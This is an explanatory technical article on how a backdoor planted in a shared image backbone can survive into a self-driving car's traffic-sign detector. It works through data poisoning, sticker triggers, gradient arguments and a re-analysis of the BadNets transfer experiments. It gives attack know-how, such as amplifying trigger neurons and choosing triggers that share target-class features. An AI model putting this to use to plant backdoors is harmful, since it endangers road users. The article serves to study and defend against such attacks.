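# How a backdoor in a shared image network carries over to traffic-sign detection in self-driving cars

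## Backdoors, shared backbones and traffic-sign detectors

An object detector is a neural network that draws a rectangle around each object in a picture and labels it. Cars with traffic-sign recognition run such a detector on images from a forward-facing camera. Developers usually build the detector on a backbone, an image network that another organisation has already trained. They then add their own layers, called the detection head, to locate and label the signs.

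Building detectors on shared backbones carries a security risk. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained network that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works normally. A detector built on a backdoored backbone may inherit the backdoor. A sticker on a stop sign could then make the car's software detect a speed limit sign, or no sign at all. How likely this is depends first of all on what the detector does with its backbone.

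### One camera frame through Faster R-CNN

Much of the research on backdoored detectors uses Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). The design is old for the field, but its stages are easy to tell apart.

The software first rescales the camera frame so that its shorter side is 600 pixels, then passes it through the backbone. In one common version, the backbone comes from VGG-16, an image-classification network, and has 13 convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the previous one. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to more complex shapes. The backbone outputs a feature map, a grid of about 60 by 40 cells for an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 512 numbers in each cell. Neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart in the image, so a stop sign 48 pixels wide covers roughly three cells by three, and a sticker on it may cover less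 than one cell.

A small region proposal network then slides over this grid. Each position has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three proportions. For each anchor, the network estimates whether the box holds any object and outputs four numbers that move and resize the box. The moves are fractions of the anchor's width and height, and the size changes are natural logarithms of the scale factors. An output of 0.25 for the horizontal move shifts an anchor 128 pixels wide by 32 pixels to the right, and an output of −0.69 for the width halves it. A 1,000 by 600 image has roughly 20,000 anchors. The software drops boxes that largely duplicate a higher-scoring neighbour, which leaves about 2,000, and keeps the 300 highest-scoring as proposals.

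Proposals vary in size, but the layers that follow need a fixed input size. Girshick's *Fast R-CNN* (2015) solved this problem with region-of-interest pooling, which divides the part of the feature map inside each proposal into a grid, such as 7 by 7, and keeps the largest value in each section. A strong response in a single cell of the feature map therefore passes through at full strength, whether it came from the sign's lettering or from a sticker.

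The pooled features go to the last layers of the head, which have two outputs. One gives a probability for every class plus a catch-all "background" class. The other gives four box corrections for each class except background. For each proposal, a detector for three kinds of sign (stop, speed limit, warning) therefore produces four probabilities and twelve box corrections. Finally, the software removes duplicate boxes again, one class at a time, so a "stop" box and a "speed limit" box can both remain on the same sign.

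The proposal network and the classifying layers use the same feature map. On the graphics card that Ren and colleagues used, the backbone took 141 of the 198 milliseconds per image and the proposals only 10, so sharing saves a lot of computation. Because of this sharing, a disturbance in the backbone can affect both whether the detector finds a sign and how it labels the sign.

Other detectors, such as the YOLO family, skip the separate proposal step and predict boxes and labels in one pass. The detectors tested in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) still use convolutional backbones pre-trained on large-scale image classification.

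### Borrowing and retraining a backbone

Developers borrow backbones to save data and computing time. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first study to move a backdoor between traffic-sign networks, estimates that training an image network from scratch takes weeks on many processors, while adapting an existing one takes a few hours on a single graphics card. Its collection of US traffic signs had 8,612 images, which is few for a network with millions of weights. Backbones are usually trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Filters that respond to edges and shapes in those photographs are useful for road signs too.

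Girshick turns an ImageNet classifier into a detector with three changes. He replaces the last pooling layer with region-of-interest pooling, replaces the final 1,000-class layer with the two detector outputs, and lets the network accept a list of regions along with the image. The other layers start with their pre-trained weights.

Further training, called fine-tuning, then adapts the network to the new task. For each region, the training procedure takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class and, if the region contains an object, adds the error in the predicted box. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The developer chooses how far back into the network these adjustments reach.

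With a frozen backbone, the developer trains only the head and leaves the supplier's backbone weights unchanged. Partial fine-tuning also adjusts some backbone layers, generally the later ones. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025), tuning all layers can give high accuracy but risks overfitting on a small dataset and losing useful general features, while freezing takes less computation but may adapt badly if the new images differ much from the original training images.

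Girshick measured the difference on a standard test of 20 everyday object classes, using mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines correct labels with correct box positions. With all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 frozen, the detector scored 61.4. Training the last nine raised this to 66.9, and training the last eleven raised it to 67.2. He left the first two frozen because training them exceeded the graphics card's memory. Ren and colleagues likewise kept the first four layers of VGG-16 frozen. A detector described as "fine-tuned" may therefore still have unchanged backbone layers, and anyone judging whether a backdoor could survive needs to know which layers were trained.

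In Girshick's 2015 experiments, freezing lowered detection accuracy by more than five points, which gave developers a reason to retrain. That reason has since weakened. *DINOv3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art detection results from a comparatively small detector of 100 million parameters trained on top of a frozen backbone, and calls it the first competitive detector of that kind that its authors know of. It lists as an advantage that a single pass through the backbone can supply features for several tasks. This arrangement also carries whatever the backbone contains, including any backdoor, unchanged into each of those tasks.

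### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Gu and colleagues define a backdoored network by two conditions. It must reach the accuracy the user demands on ordinary validation images, or the user would reject it. On any input with the trigger, its output must also differ from that of an honestly trained network. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the false label, called the target class, in advance. An untargeted attack only requires that the output be wrong.

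The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and, in the simplest case, labels those images as the target class. Training reduces the error over all images together, so the network learns the trigger as a reliable clue to that class, alongside the genuine ones. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call the share of manipulated images the poisoning rate, so 300 manipulated images out of 10,000 make a rate of 3%. Their survey also covers "clean-label" attacks, which leave the labels plausible, and attacks that alter the weights of a finished network without changing the training data.

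Gu and colleagues explain how one network can hold both behaviours by picturing two networks side by side. One classifies signs, the other recognises the trigger, and a final layer lets the second overrule the first. An attacker cannot add a second network to a design that the user has fixed, but training on poisoned data can produce weights that make the single network do both jobs.

Adversarial examples can look similar to backdoor attacks on the road, since both may involve a sticker on a stop sign and a wrong label. But adversarial examples work on a network that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a pattern that exploits mistakes the network already makes, and has to use whatever the search finds. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern first, perhaps an ordinary yellow Post-it note, and training teaches the network to respond to it. Some attacks combine the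 two and need both a poisoned network and a specially computed pattern.

Showing the same trigger to a clean network tests whether its effect depends on a backdoor. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) ran this test with a trigger meant to make objects vanish from a detector's output. It succeeded less than 5% of the time on clean detectors, so the trigger was not merely covering up the object.

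### Who must do what

A threat model describes what the attacker can do and what the defender can see. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the life-cycle stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An inherited backdoor in a sign detector involves three parties.

The attacker needs control over the backbone before the developer gets it. The attacker could be the organisation that trained the network, someone who uploads a doctored copy to a public repository, or someone who breaks into the server that hosts the file. In Gu and colleagues' model, such an attacker may do anything to the training process, including setting weights by hand, but does not control what the developer does afterwards. The detection head does not exist yet, and the attacker may not know the developer's list of sign classes. Gu and colleagues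 therefore count a transferred attack as successful if the trigger merely makes the new network's output differ from that of an honestly trained one. To cause a particular wrong label, the attacker has to know or guess something about the developer's task.

The developer has the backbone's weights, can test its accuracy on public or private images, and has clean data for the new task. But the developer normally doesn't know the trigger and often lacks the original training data. In Abbasi and colleagues' terms, the developer is a defender with "white-box" access to the model but "model-only" access otherwise. Testing accuracy on clean images helps little, because the attacker designed the backbone to pass that test.

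Finally, someone who knows the trigger pattern has to place it on the road where a camera will capture it large and clear enough to register. Experiments that paste the trigger into image files skip this step.

Many studies of detectors assume a different attacker. Chan and colleagues, for example, consider one who publishes a poisoned dataset of images with bounding boxes but does not take part in the training. The whole detector, including its head, then learns the trigger from that data. This shows that a detector can hold a backdoor, but it is weaker evidence about a backbone poisoned before anyone attached a head to it.

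### Kinds of failure

An image classifier can only give the wrong label. A detector can fail in more ways, and Chan and colleagues built attacks for the main ones:

- a wrong label, either on the object next to the trigger or on every object in the image;
- a missed object, where the box disappears or its confidence falls below the reporting threshold;
- an invented object, where the trigger itself gets a box and a label.

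A missed stop sign may lead a car to drive on, while a falsely detected one may make it brake unnecessarily. *ShrinkBox* (2025) describes a subtler attack on collision avoidance, in which the detector finds and labels the object correctly but draws the box too small.

### How researchers score detectors and attacks

For classifiers, clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model labels correctly. Detectors need a measure that includes position, so researchers compare a predicted box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box commonly counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.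 Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes.

The choice of IoU threshold has a large effect on mAP. Some studies report mAP only at a threshold of 0.5, and others average it over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports both. On the same images, Girshick's detector scored 35.9 at 0.5 and 19.7 when averaged over the range.

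A detector's mAP on clean images doesn't measure how it responds to triggers. Even on triggered images, mAP may barely change when an attack targets one class, because it averages over all classes. When Chan and colleagues made a Faster R-CNN trained on 80 classes miss people, average precision for "person" fell from 56.8 to 11.2, but mAP fell only from 36.9 to 36.1.

For a classifier, attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target class, ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = t], where T adds the trigger to image x, f is the network and t is the target class. There is no single definition for detectors. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) divides the number of successfully manipulated objects by the total and defines success differently for each attack. *DETOUR* (2026) counts whole images, and when the attack targets a specific wrong label, one mislabelled box is enough for the image to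 count as a success. *CIS-BA* counts video frames, with separate rates for misclassified and undetected objects, and adds a false trigger rate for frames in which the attack fires without the trigger.

### One hundred stop signs

A made-up test shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a researcher photographs 100 stop signs, one per image, each with the trigger attached, and the target class is "speed limit". The detector puts only a speed-limit box on 30 signs, and both a speed-limit box and a stop box on 25. It labels 8 only as warning signs, gives 12 no box, and labels the remaining 25 only as stop signs.

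| What counts as success | Signs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A speed-limit box appears on the sign | 30 + 25 | 55% |
| A speed-limit box appears and the stop box is gone | 30 | 30% |
| Any wrong label appears and the stop box is gone | 30 + 8 | 38% |
| The stop box is gone, whatever replaces it | 30 + 8 + 12 | 50% |
| The sign has no box at all | 12 | 12% |
| Anything other than a lone, correct stop box | 30 + 25 + 8 + 12 | 75% |

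The detector and the photographs are the same in every row. *BadDet+* (2026) uses the first rule for wrong-label attacks, following Chan and colleagues, and the fourth for disappearance attacks. Alongside the first rule, it reports the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that still receive their original label. Here that rate is 50%, and the first rule's 55% includes 25 signs that still have a stop box. Whether a car would stop at those 25 depends on how the software that receives the detections handles two conflicting labels, which neither figure measures.

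The measured success rate also depends on what is counted. If an image contains two stop signs and the trigger changes the label of one, the success rate is 50% counted by object and 100% counted by image. A moving car also records the same sign in many frames, so a trigger that works in half of the frames does not necessarily work on half of the signs. A clean detector makes mistakes too. If it missed 5 of these 100 signs with the sticker attached, the backdoor would account for a net 45 of the 50 lost stop boxes.

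## What the mathematics of retraining predicts

A detector can be written as g(f(x)), where the backbone f turns the image x into features and g is the head. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, use this form for a detector whose backbone comes from an attacker and whose head the developer trains on clean images. A little algebra shows that if the backbone is frozen, this training leaves the path from the trigger to a wrong label largely intact, but the attacker can no longer choose the label.

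### The gradient for a single weight

The simplest head has one layer. It scores each class k by multiplying each feature a_j by a weight w_kj, then adding the results and a constant b_k: s_k = Σ_j w_kj·a_j + b_k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m). If c is the correct class, the classification loss is −log p_c = −s_c + log Σ_m exp(s_m).

Training lowers the loss by following its slope. The slope with respect to the score s_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The score itself changes by a_j for each unit of w_kj. Multiplying the two gives the gradient for the weight:

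∂L/∂w_kj = (p_k − y_k)·a_j

Each training step multiplies this gradient by a small learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. Suppose the head gives a stop sign an 82% probability of being a stop sign, and feature j has the value 2. The gradient for the "stop" weight is −0.18 × 2 = −0.36, so at a learning rate of 0.001 the weight rises by 0.00036.

If feature j responds only to the trigger, a_j is zero on every clean image. The gradient for the weights from that feature to the classes is then also zero, no matter how wrong the head's answer is, so clean training never corrects those weights. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive the same dependence of the gradient on the features for a linear head in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used the argument in *Fine-Pruning* to explain why retraining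 often fails as a defence, and *BAN* (2024) gives the same reason, that clean data does not activate the backdoor.

The uncorrected weights stay near their random starting values because only weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, still acts on them. Ren and colleagues drew the starting weights of new layers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Without momentum, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.0005 would leave about 97.5% of the starting value after 50,000 steps. Ren and colleagues also used momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each update into later ones and makes the shrinkage about ten times as strong, so about 78% remains.

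### A stop sign in numbers

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measured. Without a sticker, a stop sign scores 4.0 for "stop" and 2.5 for "speed limit". The trigger feature has leftover weights of −0.02 to "stop" and +0.03 to "speed limit".

| Activation of the trigger feature | "Stop" score | "Speed limit" score | Probability of "stop", counting only these two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
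| 0 (no sticker) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 82% |
| 10 | 4.0 − 0.2 = 3.8 | 2.5 + 0.3 = 2.8 | 73% |
| 200 | 4.0 − 4.0 = 0.0 | 2.5 + 6.0 = 8.5 | 0.02% |

At an activation of 10, the detector still classifies the sign correctly. If the attacker makes the feature 20 times as strong before releasing the backbone, the detector misclassifies the sign with high confidence, so a confidence threshold would not filter out the error.

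The example favors the attacker, because its two weights lie two and three standard deviations from zero. The difference between two randomly drawn weights is typically about 0.014. An activation of 10 therefore typically moves the gap between the scores by about 0.14, but the speed limit score needs to gain 1.5. At an activation of 200, the typical movement is 2.8, and "speed limit" overtakes "stop" in about 30% of random draws. Adding trigger features increases the effect less than proportionally, because their leftover weights have random signs and partly cancel. A hundred features at an activation of 10 typically have the same effect as one feature at 100.

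### Why the error is usually not the one the attacker chose

Training on poisoned images tied the trigger feature to the target class in the final layer of the attacker's network. The developer discards that layer and adds a new one whose weights are drawn at random, with no bias toward any class. If the trigger's contribution outweighs all others, the detector picks the class with the largest random weight left on the trigger feature after retraining. In a detector for three kinds of sign, each of the four outputs, including "background", has a one-in-four chance of being picked. A trigger sticker on a stop sign reinforces the correct reading if that output is "stop" and makes the detector miss the sign if it is "background".

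The error is arbitrary, but a given detector should make much the same mistake whenever the same features activate, because the software draws the random weights only once, before training. Another detector trained on the same backbone from different random weights may make a different mistake. An attacker with access to a finished car could test it to find out which mistake its detector makes.

The gradient for the box corrections also contains the factor a_j, so their leftover weights survive retraining too. But Girshick initialized those weights with a standard deviation of 0.001, a tenth of the value for the label weights. For a detector initialized this way, the algebra predicts wrong labels well before displaced boxes.

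An attacker can still get a chosen label, however, if the trigger activates features that genuine examples of the target class also activate. For example, clean speed limit signs activate a feature that responds to black digits on white, so the developer's own training builds up a positive weight from that feature to "speed limit". If that weight reaches 0.5, an activation of 10 adds 5.0 to the score, and the stop sign in the illustration scores 7.5 for "speed limit" without any amplification.

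*TrojanZoo* (2020) found that most attacks seemed insensitive to the classifier placed on top of the backdoored network, and gives a similar explanation: the attack shifts an image's features towards the target class, and a simple, nearly linear classifier passes the shift on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues exploit this effect with triggers that carry the texture of the target class. This can work on a sign detector only if the developer's list of classes includes the target or something that looks like it.

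### When clean images activate the trigger feature

The argument so far assumes that a_j is exactly zero on clean images, which is not always true. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) varied the training settings of a known attack and found networks in which clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons. When Gu and colleagues amplified the trigger neurons in their sign network, it lost some accuracy on clean signs, which would not have happened if those neurons had stayed at zero on them.

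Even a small response matters over a long training run. With an activation of 0.1 and an error p_k − y_k of 0.1, one step at a learning rate of 0.001 moves the weight by 0.00001, ignoring momentum. After 3,000 such steps in the same direction, the weight has moved by 0.03, as much as the larger leftover weight in the illustration. Real errors change sign and shrink during training, so the actual movement is probably smaller.

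This correction fits the weight to whatever clean regions activate the feature and does not specifically target the backdoor. In Girshick's procedure, three-quarters of the sampled regions are background. If a feature for a yellow sticker also responds weakly to yellow shop fronts, training will tend to associate the feature with "background", and the sticker could then make the detector miss signs. This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result.

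### Several new layers, and normalisation

Many heads have more than one layer. Zhu and colleagues show that the gradient for a weight in any layer is still an error signal multiplied by the incoming activation, so the first new layer's weights for a silent trigger feature stay random. These weights turn the trigger into a random pattern across the next set of neurons, and later layers, trained on clean images, convert that pattern into scores. The later layers' weights may be much larger than 0.01, so the algebra no longer gives a simple estimate of the size of the error, but the attacker still has no control over the label.

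The number of new layers depends on the design. In their transfer experiment, Gu and colleagues retrained three fully connected layers from scratch. Girshick's detector has new weights only in its output layers, so a backdoor's signal can travel further through the network before it reaches randomly initialized weights.

Many networks also rescale their features, which changes the calculation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the features and divides by their standard deviation. With 512 features, no single one can then exceed about 22.6, the square root of 512, however much the attacker amplifies it. With a leftover weight of 0.03, that feature could add at most about 0.7 to a score. But the same division shrinks the features of the real sign, so a very strong trigger might still cause an error by making them too small for the detector to recognise the sign.

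Batch normalisation rescales each feature using that feature's average and spread, recorded during training. If the supplier's average included triggered images, a silent feature becomes a small negative constant instead of zero. Its weights then have a gradient, and training adjusts them much as it adjusts b_k. If the developer records new values on clean images alone, the spread of a silent feature is close to zero, and dividing by it would make the trigger stronger.

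### Where the sticker has to be

Region pooling passes on only the features inside a sign's proposed box, so a sticker on a lamp post across the road should have little effect on the sign's label. The trigger has to lie in or near the box. A nearby trigger can work because each cell of the feature map also responds to the image around its own position. Girshick notes that the part of the image that can influence a region is often very large.

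Pooling also affects which of the head's weights the trigger acts through. A sign that covers 3 by 3 cells is pooled into a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell supplies about five of the 49 sections. The next layer has separate weights for each section, so a trigger in one cell acts through about five leftover weights per neuron. Moving the sticker from the corner of the sign to its centre changes which weights those are, so the same detector could make a different mistake or none.

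A sticker near the edge of the sign may fall inside some of the detector's overlapping proposals and outside others, which is one way a sign can get both a "stop" and a "speed limit" box.

Box-by-box labelling is a further obstacle to a backdoor in a backbone trained to classify whole photographs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that poisoning normally places the trigger on a whole image, so the network learns to associate the target class with the trigger and its surroundings together. Its association with the trigger alone is weaker. When a detector classifies one small region, that region may not contain the combination required to activate the backdoor, even if the backbone's weights have not changed.

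### What full fine-tuning changes

When the developer also trains the backbone, the weights of a neuron that outputs zero on clean images still get no gradient. The layers before it do change, because clean images activate them too. Suppose a trigger neuron combines two earlier features, one for yellow and one for small squares, by the rule 2 × yellow + 2 × square − 10, with negative results set to zero. The sticker gives each feature a value of 5, so the neuron's activation is 10. With only one of the features present, the activation is zero.

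If fine-tuning on road signs lowers both responses to the sticker from 5 to 4, the activation falls from 10 to 6, so a 20% drop in the responses causes a 40% drop in the activation. If both responses fall to 2.5, the activation is zero and the backdoor no longer works. If they rise to 6 instead, the activation rises to 14, but yellow alone now produces an activation of 2. Clean images containing yellow then start to activate the neuron, and training can change its weights directly.

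Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for linear networks in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Gradient steps do not change the backbone's response to an input at right angles to all the fine-tuning images, so a trigger of that kind would keep its features through full fine-tuning. A sticker made of ordinary colours and edges overlaps with normal road images, so it would be at best partly protected from retraining.

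Kumar and colleagues also found that a random new head makes the distortion worse, because its large early errors feed back into the backbone. In their experiments, training the head first and then the whole network changed the features 10 to 100 times less than training the whole network from the start. Training the head first might therefore preserve more of a backdoor. But *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) measured about the same distortion with both procedures, so this prediction is uncertain.

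### Theories of backdoor forgetting

A more general formula covers all the weights at once. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered images produce the output the attacker wants. After one clean training step with learning rate η, the new loss is approximately

L_bd − η·⟨g_bd, g_clean⟩

The term in angle brackets multiplies the backdoor gradient by the clean gradient at each weight and adds up the products. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses this approximation for language models, but it holds for any network trained in small gradient steps. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the sum is positive and weakens it if the sum is negative. Silent neurons add nothing to the sum, while shared earlier layers can raise or lower it. *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a bound for models trained on images and text, and concludes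 that clean fine-tuning does not reduce attack success if the two gradients align and the learning rate is small.

Zhu and colleagues treat the clean task and the backdoor as two skills learned in sequence. If the weights move only a little and the two skills' gradients are at right angles, training on one does not disturb the other. To remove a backdoor, training has to work directly against it while staying at right angles to the clean task, which ordinary clean training does not do. They add that the gradients are often not at right angles in practice, so clean training may weaken some backdoors by accident. *Fine-Pruning* describes such a case. When the attacker puts the backdoor in neurons that clean images also use, fine-tuning updates those neurons' weights.

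*Selective Amnesia* (2022) attributes weak forgetting to the other factor in the gradient, the error p_k − y_k. A backdoored network already labels most clean images correctly, so its errors are small and its weights hardly move. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) finds that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the weights in a region where the backdoor still works, and that moving them further from their starting point weakens the backdoor.

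Both analyses concern a network that keeps its original task, so they probably overstate how well a backdoor survives full fine-tuning into a new detector. A new four-class head initially gives each class a probability of about 25%, so its early errors are large and can change the backbone's weights much more than retraining on the original task would. Consistent with this, *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that two backdoors stored in the weights of German traffic-sign networks weakened after retraining on Belgian signs.

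None of this rules out a backdoor designed to survive retraining. The attacker would need to supply weights close to a point where the clean loss is at a local minimum and the backdoor still works, and *Fine-Pruning* could not prove that no such weights exist. The paper notes that adding enough random noise to the weights before fine-tuning would erase any backdoor, but in the limit this amounts to training the network from scratch.

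## Experiments that moved a backdoor between traffic-sign networks

Gu and colleagues tested whether a sign detector retrained from a backdoored network keeps the backdoor. Acting as the attacker, they trained a backdoored detector for US signs. They then acted as the customer and retrained it on clean images of Swedish signs. The US results show how strong the backdoor was while the attacker controlled the whole network, providing a baseline for judging how much of it remained after retraining.

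### The poisoned US detector

The detector was a Faster R-CNN with a small backbone of five convolutional layers, the last of which produced 256 features per cell. Three fully connected layers then classified each region. The 8,612 US images show three classes of sign: stop, speed limit and warning.

Gu and colleagues tried three stickers as triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat at the bottom of the sign. They poisoned training images by pasting in the sticker digitally, using the sign's bounding box to place and scale it. They could not tilt it to match a sign seen at an angle, because the dataset does not record angles. They labelled the poisoned stop signs "speed limit" and trained a separate detector for each sticker.

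| Detector | Stop, clean | Speed limit, clean | Warning, clean | Average, clean | Stop signs with sticker labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of the stop signs. Gu and colleagues think the backdoored detectors would pass validation because their average accuracy on clean signs is close enough to the honest detector's. But accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell in all three, and it fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the detector backdoored with the bomb sticker. The average changed much less because every sign counts equally and speed limit signs are the smallest class. The four reported averages are consistent with speed limit signs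 making up about 22% of the test set.

A customer who checked each class separately might therefore have become suspicious of the bomb detector. Comparing it with a detector of the same design without a backdoor would have helped, but a customer who downloads a network to avoid training one is unlikely to have such a detector.

Gu and colleagues trained a second group of detectors to give triggered signs a random wrong label. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on triggered signs was only 1.3%. When they tested the detector without a backdoor on the same images, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, with a drop of almost 16 points on speed limit signs. The sticker alone therefore lowered accuracy, so the Swedish experiment also needed a detector without a backdoor for comparison.

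The stickers in these tests were added digitally to images. Gu and colleagues then put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled the stop sign a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a backdoor learned from digitally pasted squares can respond to a real piece of paper, but one photograph is not enough to tell how often it would do so at other distances and angles or in other light.

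### Retraining for Swedish signs

The Swedish dataset has five categories, so the customer in the second experiment enlarges the output layer. The customer keeps the convolutional layers frozen and trains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. Gu and colleagues note in the 2019 revision of their paper that the developers of a Chinese sign detector had recently used the same strategy, and that popular tutorials recommend it. For comparison, they retrained a US detector without the backdoor in the same way.

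| Swedish category | Honest, with sticker | Backdoored, with sticker | Gap with sticker | Honest, clean | Backdoored, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 71.9% | 62.4% | 9.5 points | 69.5% | 74.0% |
| Mandatory | 50.5% | 46.7% | 3.8 points | 55.3% | 69.0% |
| Prohibitory | 85.4% | 77.5% | 7.9 points | 89.7% | 85.8% |
| Warning | 50.8% | 40.9% | 9.9 points | 68.1% | 63.5% |
| Other | 56.9% | 44.2% | 12.7 points | 59.3% | 61.4% |
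| Average | 70.2% | 61.6% | 8.6 points | 72.7% | 74.9% |

On clean images, the detector with the backdoored backbone was slightly more accurate than the one without a backdoor, so an accuracy test would have given the customer no reason for concern. With the sticker, it classified 61.6% of the signs correctly, against 70.2% for the other detector. The backdoor therefore lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Relative to their own accuracy on clean images, the backdoored detector lost 13.3 points when the sticker was added and the other lost 2.5, a difference of 10.8.

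Either way, the effect is much smaller than on US signs. The paper's plots of neuron activity come from the detector trained to give random wrong labels, so Gu and colleagues probably transferred that one. On triggered US signs, it scored 80.7 points below the clean detector. If it was the source, replacing the fully connected layers removed about nine-tenths of the effect, even though the backbone had not changed. A loss of this kind follows from the gradient argument, because the new layers have only small random weights on the trigger features.

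The result also rests on few measurements. Gu and colleagues give a single figure for each category and detector, with no range from repeated training. On clean mandatory signs, the backdoored detector scored 13.7 points higher than the one without a backdoor. Nothing about the attack explains that lead, so retrained detectors can evidently differ by a lot for other reasons. The results on signs with the sticker are more persuasive, because the backdoored detector scored lower in all five categories, by between 3.8 and 12.7 points.

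The customer's detector inherited a loss of accuracy, but Gu and colleagues do not report which wrong labels it gave. If the source was the detector trained on random labels, it had no single target class to pass on. The experiment is therefore not evidence that an attacker can make a retrained detector classify stop signs as speed limit signs. The 90.3% to 94.2% success rates for that error come from detectors the attacker trained from start to finish.

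The two tasks were also very similar. The US network already found and classified road signs, and its backbone had learned from images with a sticker inside the sign's bounding box. *The Ripple Effect* (2025), a study of backdoors in language models, uses the transfer from American to Swedish signs as its example of an attack that assumes the new task resembles the old one. If a developer starts from a general image classifier instead, the backdoor has to survive a change of task as well as a new head. The Swedish detector presumably inherited the attacker's region proposal network as well as the backbone, since that network is convolutional and Gu and colleagues mention retraining only the fully connected layers.

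### The neurons that respond to the sticker

Gu and colleagues checked what remained of the backdoor after the transfer by averaging the activity of the last convolutional layer over clean images and over triggered ones. In the US detector, three groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the other neurons. The same three groups responded to the sticker on Swedish signs. The backbone therefore still detected the trigger, and the backdoor's weakness lay in the path from those neurons to the new labels.

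Gu and colleagues found no filters in the first layer dedicated to the trigger, although they had found some in a simpler network that reads handwritten digits. In the digit images, the trigger always appeared in the same corner at the same size. On road signs, the trigger is a sticker that appears at many sizes and angles, and they suggest that the detector may build up its response to it over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes. If so, a customer would not find the backdoor by looking at the first layer's filters, which are the easiest to interpret.

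An attacker who knows which neurons respond to the trigger can also strengthen them. Gu and colleagues multiplied these neurons' input weights and biases by a factor k before releasing the US network. Each of these neurons outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias, so multiplying the weights and bias by k multiplies the output by k. They then retrained each version of the network on clean Swedish signs.

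| Factor k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with sticker | Gap to honest detector with sticker (70.2%) | Drop from own clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 8.6 points | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 20.5 points | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 25.1 points | 23.2 points |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 29.7 points | 24.8 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 35.9 points | 28.1 points |
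| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 37.4 points | 28.0 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 39.4 points | 28.6 points |

The first three columns are Gu and colleagues' figures, and the last two follow from them by subtraction. Accuracy with the sticker falls at every step across seven separately retrained detectors. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to produce such a steady decline, so this table is better evidence than the single comparison at k = 1 that the trigger neurons caused the errors.

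Above k = 50, however, the drop caused by the sticker barely changes, staying at about 28 points. The gap to the honest detector keeps widening almost entirely because the backdoored detector gets worse on clean signs. Even at k = 100, the backdoored detector classifies 30.8% of triggered signs correctly. This could be because a very strong trigger pushes most signs towards the same label, so signs that really belong to that category still count as correct, but this cannot be checked without a breakdown of the wrong labels.

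Gu and colleagues also do not report how accurately the amplified networks classify US signs. The original head would receive the amplified features too, so accuracy on US signs could also fall. A customer could test this before any retraining and might reject the download if it had.

### Where the 25% figure comes from

The paper's abstract reports a headline result of a 25% average drop in accuracy when the trigger is present. This does not match the results of simply retraining the poisoned detector, which lost 8.6 points against the honest detector and 13.3 points against its own clean accuracy, the latter a proportional loss of 18%.

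The number does match the amplified version at k = 20. With the sticker, that detector scored 45.1% and the honest one 70.2%, a difference of 25.1 points. The paper highlights k = 20 as causing a drop of more than 25% in return for a 3% drop on clean images. The 3% figure does not fit the table, where clean accuracy at k = 20 was 68.3%, 4.4 points below the honest detector and 6.6 below the version without amplification.

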